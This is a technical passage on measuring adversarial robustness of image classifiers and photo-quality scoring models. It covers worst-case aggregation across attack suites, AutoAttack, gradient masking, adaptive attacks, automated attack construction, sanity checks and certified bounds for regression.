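| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Mean error | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

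Averaging over the attacks gives a robust accuracy of 73% and an error of 0.32. Taking the worst single attack gives 60% and 0.42, and taking the worst attack for each input gives 20% and 0.68. Only input 5 withstands all three attacks, so only the 20% figure fits the definition of robust accuracy.

The mean over attacks corresponds to an attacker who picks an attack at random, and the worst single attack to one who must use the same attack on every input. The per-input worst case corresponds to an attacker who tries every attack on each input and keeps the most effective. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this last approach "attack bundling" and argues that papers should report it. In his extreme case, each of n attacks breaks a different one of n inputs, so with 100 inputs every attack alone leaves an accuracy of 99%, but the per-input figure is zero. Carlini and colleagues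 also recommend combining results for each example before averaging.

Some attackers cannot try every attack, because a website might ban an account that submits many variants or because they might have only seconds to act. Goodfellow notes that an attacker with a copy of the model can avoid the ban by testing the variants privately. The per-input figure is therefore the natural choice for a white-box threat model.

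Separate results for each attack are still useful for diagnosis because they can reveal gradient masking. They are misleading when a paper presents a row of good results as evidence of robustness, or averages them, as the Empirical Robustness Score for ranking models does.

### Why another attack cannot improve the result

Adding an attack to the suite cannot reduce the largest error on any input. If the largest error on input i was M, it is now the larger of M and the new attack's error. An input that had already failed therefore still fails, and one that had passed may now fail. As a result, no term in the sum for robust accuracy can rise, and no term in the sum for mean error can fall.

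The mean over attacks lacks this property, so anyone could make a model look better by adding useless attacks. If a fourth attack in the example left every error at 0.1, mean robust accuracy would rise from 73% to 80% and mean error would fall from 0.32 to 0.265.

The proof assumes that the tester keeps the earlier results. If the tester reruns the old attacks with new random seeds, a lucky success may disappear and the worst-case figure may improve. All the attacks must also share a threat model. Combining an attack at 8/255 with one at 16/255 gives a result for 16/255. Carlini and colleagues add that a failure outside the stated threat model is worth knowing about but does not refute the original claim.

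It helps to include the unaltered input in the grid as an attack. Otherwise, an attack that improves a bad prediction could make the model look more accurate under attack than without one.

When a paper gives only the separate failure rates, a reader can bound the combined rate. It is at least the highest single rate, and at most the sum of the rates or 100%, whichever is lower. In the example, the separate rates are 40%, 20% and 20%, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is actually 80% because no input fails under two attacks. For the DISTS metric, Ghildyal and Liu's attacks flipped 27%, 21% and 67% of choices, so between 67% and 100% of choices flipped under at least one attack. But those attacks had different budgets, so the range applies to an attacker with all three budgets.

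### Measures that depend on the whole collection

The proof also assumes that the final figure is an average over inputs. Rank correlation is not an average, because it depends on how each rating compares with all the others, so the result may not hold for it.

Adding an attack to a suite can hide the damage done by another if the tester keeps only the largest rise in each photograph's rating. Suppose a model rates three photographs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in the same order as the human ratings. Attack A raises the first rating to 0.35 and leaves the others alone, so the first two photographs change places and Spearman's correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. Attack B raises every rating by 0.3. B produces the larger rise for all three photographs, so the tester records ratings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the correlation returns to 1.

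Every combination of permitted changes gives an upper bound on the worst-case correlation, so the tester can calculate the correlation for each attack alone and for the combined selection, then report the lowest. A search that started from that lowest combination and chose the altered version of each photograph to reduce the correlation would find a value at least as low. For pairwise choices and Recall@1, the ordinary per-input method works because those measures average over separate comparisons or queries. This treatment of rank correlation is derived here and is not published practice.

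### The same summaries in AutoAttack's results

Croce and Hein use the per-input worst case, which they call "worst case evaluation". The table compares the three summaries, in per cent, for three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The means are calculated here from the published results.

| Model | Mean of four attacks | Worst single attack | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 31.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
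| Xiao and colleagues | 43.0 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang | 48.8 | 29.10 | 26.93 |

The model by Pang and colleagues kept an accuracy of 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 35.82% under Square Attack, but both targeted attacks reduced it to zero. The mean over the four attacks is 31.3%, although the model's robust accuracy is zero. In this case, the worst single attack is enough to find the correct value.

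For Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB's failure inflates the mean, and even Square Attack alone gives a figure almost two points higher than the combined attacks do.

FAB was the strongest single attack on the model by Wang and Zhang, reducing its accuracy to 29.10%, while targeted DLR reduced it to 29.73%. All four attacks combined reduced it to 26.93%. Of the 10,000 images, FAB missed 217 that at least one other attack broke, so attacks with similar success rates did not succeed on exactly the same images.

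That gap of 2.17 points between the best single attack and the combination is the largest among the 46 models in the paper's main results, and only five models have a gap of more than one point. For most of these classifiers, combining results for each image matters less than including the right attack in the suite. The tester cannot know in advance which attack that will be, and the gap may not be as small for scoring models.

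### Running order and early stopping

A tester who wants only robust accuracy can save a great deal of computation by skipping an input once any attack has pushed it past the tolerance, because later attacks can't change that result. AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with targeted DLR, FAB and Square Attack, in order of increasing computation.

If attack k needs cₖ passes for each image and a share rₖ of the images survives the first k attacks, the average cost of the suite is about

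$$
c_1+r_1c_2+r_2c_3+r_3c_4 .
$$

For one adversarially trained model tested by Melis and colleagues, 71.4% of images survived the first attack and 67.8% remained after each later stage. AutoAttack's four stages take 200, 1,800, 2,700 and 5,000 passes, so the formula gives 6,706 passes per image, and they measured 6,683. A model with masked gradients needed only 1,818 because the first attack broke nearly two thirds of its images. Robust models therefore take longer to test. If Square Attack ran first, it could use thousands of queries on images that APGD breaks in 200 passes.

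For a deterministic model and attacks with fixed seeds, the order of the attacks doesn't affect the combined result, because an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. The order does affect how much each attack appears to contribute. If testing on an image stops after the first successful attack, the paper should label each attack's count as added failures, not as the attack's own success rate.

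### Why regression needs the full search

Early stopping makes the mean error too low. If every search in the example had stopped as soon as the error passed 0.5, at 0.51, robust accuracy would still be 20%, but the largest errors found would be 0.51 for four inputs and 0.1 for the fifth. Their mean would be 0.43 instead of 0.68.

The tester would also lose the results for every higher tolerance. With the full errors, robust accuracy in the example is 20% at a tolerance of 0.5, 40% at 0.75 and 60% at 0.85, so someone who disagrees with the tester's choice of τ can use another figure without running the attacks again. If the searches had stopped at 0.51, all five inputs would seem to pass at 0.75.

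A regression suite should run every attack to the end on every input and keep the largest error found at any point in each search, because the last image is not always the worst one. When the attacks try both to raise and to lower the prediction, the tester keeps the highest and lowest predictions for each input, since an attacker may care about only one of them.

Without early stopping, the draft regression suite runs about 11,400 passes for every photograph, including the most fragile ones. The suite would need less compute if it used early stopping on the full test set to measure robust accuracy, and ran complete searches only on a random subset to estimate the mean error.

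### Models with random outputs

The maximum causes a different problem when a model gives different outputs for the same input. Suppose a model's added noise makes it fail on 10% of runs, whatever the attacker does. Ten useless attacks produce ten altered inputs, and the tester runs the model once on each. The chance that the model fails at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The robust accuracy in the per-input summary would then be 35%, even though the model succeeds on 90% of runs.

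The effect can be larger in a search, because each query is another chance to get an extreme value. Suppose a quality model's ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and Square Attack makes 5,000 queries that have no real effect. The highest rating would be on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the attack would report a false rise of about 0.07. With Croce and Hein's settings for randomised models, the false rise would be only about 0.014.

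The cure is to score the chosen inputs again with new randomness:

1. Take the best altered input from each attack, and include the original.
2. Run the model several times on each candidate, and choose the one with the highest average error.
3. Run the model again on the chosen input, with new random numbers, and report only the average from these runs.

The last step removes the bias because the tester doesn't use the new runs to make the choice. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the damage from one permitted change, so on average it cannot exceed the true worst case. For robust accuracy, the tester reports the share of new runs within the tolerance, averaged over inputs. The guarantee about adding attacks becomes approximate because noise in step 2 can make the tester replace a harmful input with a less harmful one.

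Goodfellow recommends choosing the input with the best average over repeated runs. Croce and Hein do this with five runs for each image. On one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier, the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 48.81% and 49.37%, and choosing between them for each image reduced it to 45.56%. If the same five runs were used both to choose the attack and to calculate the accuracy, part of that further drop could be due to selection bias.

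The worst of several runs is the right figure to report when an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. For example, a seller who may upload the same photograph ten times needs only one high rating. The threat model should then include the number of attempts, and the tester should simulate exactly that many.

### Robustness as a curve

A single robust accuracy applies to one budget, and a different budget may put the models in a different order. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a paper from July 2026, replace the single figure with a curve of robust accuracy against ε. Their attacks look for the smallest change that makes a classifier fail, as FAB does. If an attack finds a distance d(x) for image x, one run gives the whole curve:

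$$
\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of test images with } d(x)>\varepsilon .
$$

To combine several attacks, they keep the smallest distance found for each image. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, shows the worst case for each image at every budget. Adding an attack or more queries to an existing run can only lower the curve. The area under it is the average smallest distance, which Carlini and colleagues list as an alternative measure of robustness.

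Scionis and colleagues rate an attack by how close its robust-accuracy curve comes to the frontier. Suppose the frontier distances for two images are 0.02 and 0.04, and one attack finds 0.03 and 0.04. The frontier reaches zero robust accuracy at 0.04. Up to that budget, the area above the frontier is 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 and the area above the attack's curve is 0.04 − 0.035 = 0.005, so the attack scores 0.005 / 0.01 = 50%.

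They then use this score to build suites from a pool of seven attacks, with random restarts and target classes as options. The procedure starts with no queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass. At each step, it gives more queries to the attack that improves the average score most per added query, until it has used the total budget. The budgets are 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger suite extends the smaller one, so a tester can stop at 4,000 and continue later.

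Scionis and colleagues chose the suites on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The table compares the largest suite with AutoAttack on those 13 models. (An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes.)

| Budget type | Equal or better over the whole curve | Equal or better at the usual ε | Mean robust accuracy at the usual ε, compared with AutoAttack |
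|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower is better here because it means the attacks found more failures. The whole-curve comparison favors the new suites, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so its curve had to be interpolated from results at ten budgets. The comparison at the usual ε is fairer. Under l2, even the 4,000-query suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries. Under l∞, AutoAttack used at most 6,691 queries and was slightly stronger than the 12,000-query suite. A tester who needs one l∞ figure has little reason to switch from AutoAttack, but one who needs a curve would have to run it many times.

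The 12,000-query suite for l∞ uses 8,700 queries for random restarts and only 100 for target classes, whereas AutoAttack uses nine target classes and no restarts. The first suite's heavy use of restarts is mildly encouraging for regression suites, which have no classes to target and depend on restarts for variety.

Model rankings changed considerably with the budget. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places over the range of budgets tested. Under l∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose l∞ curves crossed beyond the usual ε, so most of the l∞ changes probably occur at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence. Rankings also differed between the two norms, and the CIFAR-10 model with the best l∞ curve ranked only sixteenth by its l2 curve.

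Curves can also settle some comparisons early. One model's l∞ curve after 4,000 queries was already below another's after 12,000. More queries could only lower the first curve, so they could not change which model did better.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their suites do not properly test defences that mask gradients. A tester could add Square Attack, which does not use gradients, by running it at several budgets and recording the smallest at which it succeeds.

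For regression, the curve also depends on the tolerance τ, because causing an error of 0.05 usually takes a smaller change than causing an error of 0.20. Running FAB's regression analogue at one tolerance gives a curve over ε, while complete APGD and Square Attack searches at one ε give a curve over tolerances. A report can show both curves, which meet at the main choice of ε and τ.

### The cost of shortening the suite

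Testers with little computing power often shorten a suite. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tests a classifier that compares an image's internal features with typical features for each class. Wang drops FAB because it is less effective, cuts the attack steps from 100 to 40, and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that the reported accuracies are about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

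Disclosing the changes and estimating their effect is good practice, but the estimate has limits. Only the existing models have leaderboard scores, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on the new ones. A quarter of the test set is 2,500 images, and at an accuracy of 70%, choosing a different quarter could easily move the result by 1.6 points in either direction, three times the estimated effect.

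Wang argues that the comparisons remain fair because every model faced the same settings. That holds only if the shorter attacks miss about as many failures on each model. The new classifier has discontinuities that obstruct gradients, as Wang acknowledges, so fewer attack steps might help it more than they help the ordinary models. The evaluation includes Square Attack and attacks on smoother substitutes for the model, which reduces this risk. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 range from 1.6 to 5.6 points, but the smallest gain on CIFAR-100 is 0.4 points, or ten images.

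The paper also defines its worst case as the minimum accuracy across the attacks. Read literally, this is the accuracy under the single most effective attack, and choosing the most effective attack for each image could give a lower figure.

A tester can measure the effect of shortening a suite by running the full and short versions on the same random subset of images for every model in the comparison.

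### A reporting template

A reader needs to know how much a figure might change with a different sample of photographs. For a robust accuracy R measured on n randomly chosen inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

$$
R\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}} .
$$

With R = 62% and n = 1,000, the interval is plus or minus 3 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for very small samples or values of R near 0% or 100%, where an exact binomial interval is safer. For the five inputs in the worked example, the exact interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

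Two models tested on the same photographs need a paired comparison, because only the photographs on which their results differ affect the gap between their pass rates. If 30 of 1,000 photographs pass only with the first model and 10 pass only with the second, the gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 points either way. A reader who compared the models' separate intervals would wrongly conclude that the test could not distinguish them.

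These intervals cover only the choice of photographs, not weaknesses that the attacks missed.

The template below applies the regression draft to the image library's quality model. All results in the last column are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, and the number of attempts | Raise or lower one photograph's rating; full knowledge; l∞, 8/255; one attempt |
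| Failure | The tolerance, the reference value and the reason for choosing them | More than 0.10 from the human rating, the largest error the library accepts; fixed before testing |
| Clean results | Accuracy and mean error without an attack | 94.0%; 0.04 |
| Each attack | Robust accuracy on all inputs | APGD from the original 66.1%; from a random start 64.8%; FAB's analogue 66.9%; Square Attack 78.5% |
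| Combined result | Per-input robust accuracy and mean largest error | 62.0%; 0.13 |
| Curve | Combined robust accuracy at several budgets | 88% at 2/255; 79% at 4/255; 62% at 8/255; 31% at 16/255 |
| Computation | Passes per input and any early stopping | 5,400 passes; no early stopping |
| Randomness | Seeds, and the number of new runs used for the final score | Deterministic model; attack seeds published |
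| Sample | Number of inputs, how the tester chose them, and the interval | 1,000 photographs chosen at random; 59.0% to 65.0% |
| Departures from the suite | Every change and its measured effect | Square Attack cut from 5,000 to 2,000 queries per direction; robust accuracy 1.5 points higher on 200 photographs tested both ways |

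## Checking what the fixed suite misses

The 62.0% in that template is the share of photographs on which all four searches failed. Another search might break more of them, so the worst case over a suite covers only the attacks the tester tried. Developers also know a fixed suite in advance and can end up optimising against it.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose a developer compares two ways of training the quality model. One gives a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the suite measures 52%. The other gives only 40%, but it disturbs the gradients, so the suite measures 55%. A developer who picks the higher score will publish the less robust model. Over many experiments, this selection favours models on which the suite misses the most. In *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn of over-adaptation to AutoAttack and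 invite outsiders to attack the listed models.

The alternative is to let developers choose their own attacks, which has worked badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but Tramèr's group still found stronger attacks on all thirteen. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

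With a fixed suite, a developer cannot choose a weak attack, by accident or on purpose. The suite also takes little expert time and gives figures that readers can compare. RobustML, an earlier website, relied entirely on outsiders to test its listed defences, and too few did. A fixed suite is therefore a sensible way to compare many models, but a strong claim about one model needs an attack written for that model.

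### A defence that did well under AutoAttack

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence for image classifiers whose developers reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and passes them through a network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

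1. For each layer, subtract the highest score, so that its favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Use each class's third-highest remaining score as its final score.

Attacks on the defence that started from a blank image and aimed for the class "cat" also produced cat-like features. Researchers had previously seen such features in robust models, so this suggested that the gradients were informative.

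In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code. AutoAttack gave 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, consistent with the results in the developers' repository. They then looked for gradient masking in two ways.

They first plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes, which would trap a search that follows the gradient. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, though a large local minimum remained. Averaging over many random choices also revealed a more stable overall shape.

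The other check ran the original attack on a modified network, whose final layer had been replaced so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent as the attack was improved. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout. Each row with a plus sign adds to the attack in the row above.

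| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + gradients from a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + averaging over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more averaging, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

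The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack, though the altered images still had to fool the complete defence. All the techniques were already well known, and the hard part was choosing the right ones for this model. The tests used only 100 images, so the final CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain by about plus or minus six points, but that is much smaller than the drop of about 51 points from AutoAttack's result.

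The attack ran in stages, and the first version of this evaluation mistakenly measured each stage's perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. As a result, some changes were ten times larger than the defence allowed. One of the defence's developers found the bug, and the corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program that runs only the original defence.

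### Which models a standard test can handle

RobustBench would not have admitted this defence, because its predictions are random. The leaderboard's three admission rules exclude models that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust.

| Excluded models | Reason |
|---|---|
| Those whose gradients are generally zero | Gradient-based attacks fail, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker substitutes |
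| Those with random predictions | Random gradients weaken attacks, and robust accuracy itself needs a different definition |
| Those that solve an optimisation problem for every input | Computing gradients through the optimisation is very difficult or expensive |

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard against some defences, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear. A similar leaderboard for scoring models would exclude the median-smoothed quality model, which rates 2,000 noisy copies of each photograph. That model has a certificate, so exclusion does not imply that a model is weak.

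AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness even of a model that the leaderboard admits. The classifier by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions jump. Square Attack with 30 random restarts lowered the classifier's robust accuracy to 7.40%, less than half of AutoAttack's figure. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack.

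### Is the benchmark realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack's usual budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. They trained simple detectors to recognise altered images from their frequency patterns, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and the detector missed it. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled their undefended classifier on every image, but one detector caught all the altered images. The same detector missed 43% of images from the C&W attack and 53% from DeepFool.

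They also argue that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. When they enlarged ImageNet images from 32 to 64 pixels per side, the share of AutoAttack's images that this detector missed fell from 11% to about 4%. Smaller budgets did not solve the problem in their tests.

These results show that such a detector would usually catch someone who runs AutoAttack unchanged. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who knows about the detector, because none of the attacks tried to avoid it. Such an attacker can do much better. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack aimed at both a classifier and its detector that lowered robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

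The comparison also favours C&W and DeepFool because they look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, whereas APGD may use the whole budget. FAB looks for small changes too, but it only runs on the images APGD failed to break, and there are very few of those when the classifier is undefended.

The RobustBench paper came out before this critique and answers part of it. Its budgets come from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the correct class stays the same, and the paper does not require changes to be undetectable. It also says that robustness to small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. The objection therefore applies mainly to what people conclude from the leaderboard. If the image library screens uploads for signs of tampering, the tester should include the detector in the model under attack.

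### Automating part of the expert's work

Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They advise starting with the simplest attack that covers the whole defence and complicating it only if it fails. They also warn against inconsistent objectives, which can reach their maximum without producing a harmful input. The attack on ranking models that did less damage with a larger budget had this fault, because a penalty came to dominate its objective.

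Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the process a year later. Their tool, A3, searches for a separate attack on each defence:

1. Try removing parts of the network, or replacing their gradients with approximations, and keep the version that is easiest to attack.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images.
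3. Keep the best quarter, test them on more images, and repeat until one remains.
4. Search again on the images that this attack missed, usually until the suite has three attacks.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On ten models, A3 found adversarial examples for more of the test images than AutoAttack did, with gains of 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points. The two largest gains came from searches with extra computation. With the standard settings, A3 gained at least three points on nine models, and its largest gain was 38.1 points. On five leading models that relied on adversarial training, A3's results differed from AutoAttack's by less than 0.1 points.

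The tool was sometimes as good as an expert. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on three defences for which people had written attacks by hand.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A3 | Attack written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, with rejection of suspicious images | 77.64 | 39.54, or 26.87 with eight attacks | 31.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues, with adversarial training | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
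| Hu and colleagues, with a detector | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

For the defence by Xiao and colleagues, Yao and colleagues removed the expert's method from A3's library to see whether the tool could find a substitute. It found one that was nearly as strong. Yao and colleagues agree that people will still have to invent new kinds of attack, since A3 can only combine the parts in its library. They describe A3 as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack on the other models, but that comparison excludes the time A3 spends searching for an attack. For one leading model, A3's attack took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, but finding A3's attack took another 761 minutes.

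*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) automates a different task, building a suite once that is then applied unchanged to every model. At each step, the method, AutoAE, adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration. If one attack breaks 30 images in 50 iterations and another breaks 40 in 100, AutoAE picks the first, then looks for the attack that does best on the images still unbroken.

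They built one suite for l∞ budgets and one for l2 budgets, each using a single adversarially trained model, and applied them to 45 defences from RobustBench. The suites matched or beat existing ones on all but one defence, and set a new lowest known robust accuracy for 29. The improvements were small; for the ten leading CIFAR-10 defences under the l∞ budget, the new figures were at most 0.09 points below AutoAttack's. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so a suite built this way has no safeguard against overestimating the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

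Liu and colleagues prove that their selection method achieves at least 63% of the best success rate possible for any suite from the same pool with the same number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the suite. The proof relies on the facts that adding an attack never lowers the success rate and that each attack adds less to a larger suite than to a smaller one. Both also hold for the increase in mean largest error over the clean error, so the same guarantee applies to a regression suite built this way. This extension is derived here and is not in the paper.

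Neither tool replaced AutoAttack as the usual minimum test, although the 2026 work on attack frontiers also builds its suites by choosing the largest gain per added query. A3's choice of loss would matter little for a scoring model with one output, but its network changes and choice of search method would still be useful.

### Testing the suite on known answers

Before trusting a suite on a new quality model, a tester can run it on models whose correct result is known. The procedures below are unpublished, but they adapt published methods for classifiers.

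A linear model has an exact answer even for a full-sized photograph. If wᵢ is the weight on pixel value i, the largest possible rise in its output under an l∞ budget is

$$
D_\uparrow=\sum_i |w_i|\,\min(\varepsilon,\,m_i),
$$

where mᵢ is how far the pixel value can move in the helpful direction before it leaves the valid range. APGD should find this rise almost exactly. If it reports less, the search or its settings are at fault. If it reports more, the code is breaking the budget or the pixel limits.

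The next test masks the gradients of an undefended quality model. The tester puts Goodfellow's staircase, which rounds pixel values to steps of 1/255, in front of the model. This makes the gradients zero, so APGD will find nothing. Square Attack should get the same results with and without the rounding, because it moves pixel values by the full budget and 8/255 is a whole number of steps. If the complete suite finds an average rise of 0.40 on the original model and 0.25 on the masked one, masking alone can hide 0.15 from this suite. A second version that rounds the final rating to the nearest tenth is a harder test, because it also hinders random search.

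Neither model resembles the defence the tester wants to evaluate. The test that gave the 60% result for "Ensemble everything everywhere" solves this by keeping most of the defence in place. Zimmermann and colleagues designed it for classifiers. For each image, it keeps the network's internal layers and trains a new final layer to separate slightly altered copies from copies at the edge of the budget. Every edge copy is then an adversarial example, so a sound attack should find one.

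They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, all of which later proved weaker than reported. Eleven evaluations fell short of the required 95% success rate. One attack found adversarial examples for only 4% of the images, and the researchers discovered that its code let part of the network change during the attack. Fixing this and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the test score to 100% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

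Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, as the two evaluations that passed show. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move away from the model's prediction instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

A version for a quality model could work as follows.

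1. Take a photograph and make many randomly altered copies well inside the budget, plus one at its edge.
2. Keep the model's internal layers and fit a new final layer that rates the original and the inner copies 0.30 and the edge copy 0.70. Skip the photograph if no such layer exists.
3. Run the upward attacks. A permitted rise of 0.40 is certain to exist, so record what share of it they find.
4. Give random search the same number of model runs. If it does about as well, make the test harder by adding more inner copies.
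5. Repeat with the ratings exchanged to test the downward attacks.

Unlike a classifier test, a regression test can give an attack partial credit. An attack that reaches 0.66 has achieved 90% of the planted rise, and one that reaches 0.34 has achieved 10%. The new layer should produce outputs in the same range as the old one, because a different range might introduce or remove saturation.

### From the standard result to an adaptive attack

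Once the suite has passed these tests, the tester can run it on the real model and then try to improve on its result.

1. **Increase the effort.** On a random subset, double the iterations, restarts and queries until the results settle, and run the other checks for gradient masking. AutoAttack's 0.2-point warning is a useful threshold here too, although on 1,000 photographs it amounts to only two images.
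2. **List the parts that obstruct gradients.** In a quality model these might include image compression, rounding, sorting, a median or added noise. Average over anything random, and replace the gradient of anything that jumps.
3. **Try more than one replacement.** Yao and colleagues compared two common choices, treating the obstructing step as if it did nothing and training a small network to imitate it. For a defence that encodes pixels in coarse steps, APGD left a robust accuracy of 18.5% with the first choice and 3.7% with the second. For one that uses image compression, the first choice worked better (70.5% against 74.1%).
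4. **Write at least one attack for this model.** Start with the part that seems to provide most of the robustness, and use the simplest objective that always rises when the damage rises.
5. **Transfer attacks from an undefended model.** Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples carry over well from non-robust classifiers to robust ones, but poorly in the other direction. An undefended copy of the same network is a natural source.
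6. **Check the altered images separately.** Save them, confirm that each is within the budget, and rate them with the original model in a fresh program.

For the median-smoothed quality model, the fourth step might involve an attack that raises the mean rating instead of the median, because the mean's gradient uses every noisy copy. The median's gradient comes only from the one or two copies with the middle ratings, and it changes abruptly when another copy takes that place. The tester then measures the median on the altered photograph with new noise, much as CrossMax is removed during the attack and restored for the final test. The mean can rise without the median, for instance if a few copies get extreme ratings, so the tester should keep the image with the highest median rather than the last one.

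The report should give the adaptive result next to the suite's result. The suite's result is for comparison with other models, and the lower of the two is the better estimate of this model's robustness. Including the adaptive attack in only one model's league table result would penalise the developer who tested most thoroughly.

### Certificates for regression

Adding attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound on it. Randomised smoothing is the most scalable certification method, and the median-smoothed quality model is an example. *Position* (2025) explains that a classifier's certificate compares the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes. A scoring model has no classes to compare, so its certificate has to limit how much its output can change.

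Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, do this for a model that reports the average rating of the noisy copies instead of the median. Let the noise have standard deviation σ, and let C be the variance of the ratings of the noisy copies. No change with an l2 length below r can move the average by τ or more, where

$$
r=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}.
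$$

Suppose σ is 0.18, the noisy ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.10. Then τ²/C is 4 and r is about 0.23. Less variable ratings give a larger safe distance because they limit how much harmful behaviour there can be nearby.

The variance alone does not show how quickly the average changes. Zhang and Frank therefore also estimate G, the length of the smoothed model's gradient, which limits the shift to

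$$
\Delta(r)=\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\;\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1-r^2/\sigma^2}\;+\;rG.
$$

The last term is the change that a straight line with slope G would produce. The rest covers the worst possible curvature. In the example, if the average is flat at the photograph (G = 0), the safe distance grows from 0.23 to 0.25. At the other extreme, if a steady slope accounts for all the variation in the noisy ratings, G is 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28, and the safe distance is 0.36.

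The earlier methods α-smoothing and RS-Reg estimate how often the noisy outputs fall within an acceptable range. Zhang and Frank argue that this discards information about the gradient. They also point out that the range surrounds the original model's prediction, although the smoothed model is the one in use. They report that using the gradient gives significantly larger certified distances than α-smoothing when predicting the rotation of handwritten digits. Their formulas are exact for the true variance and gradient, but in practice a tester estimates both from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

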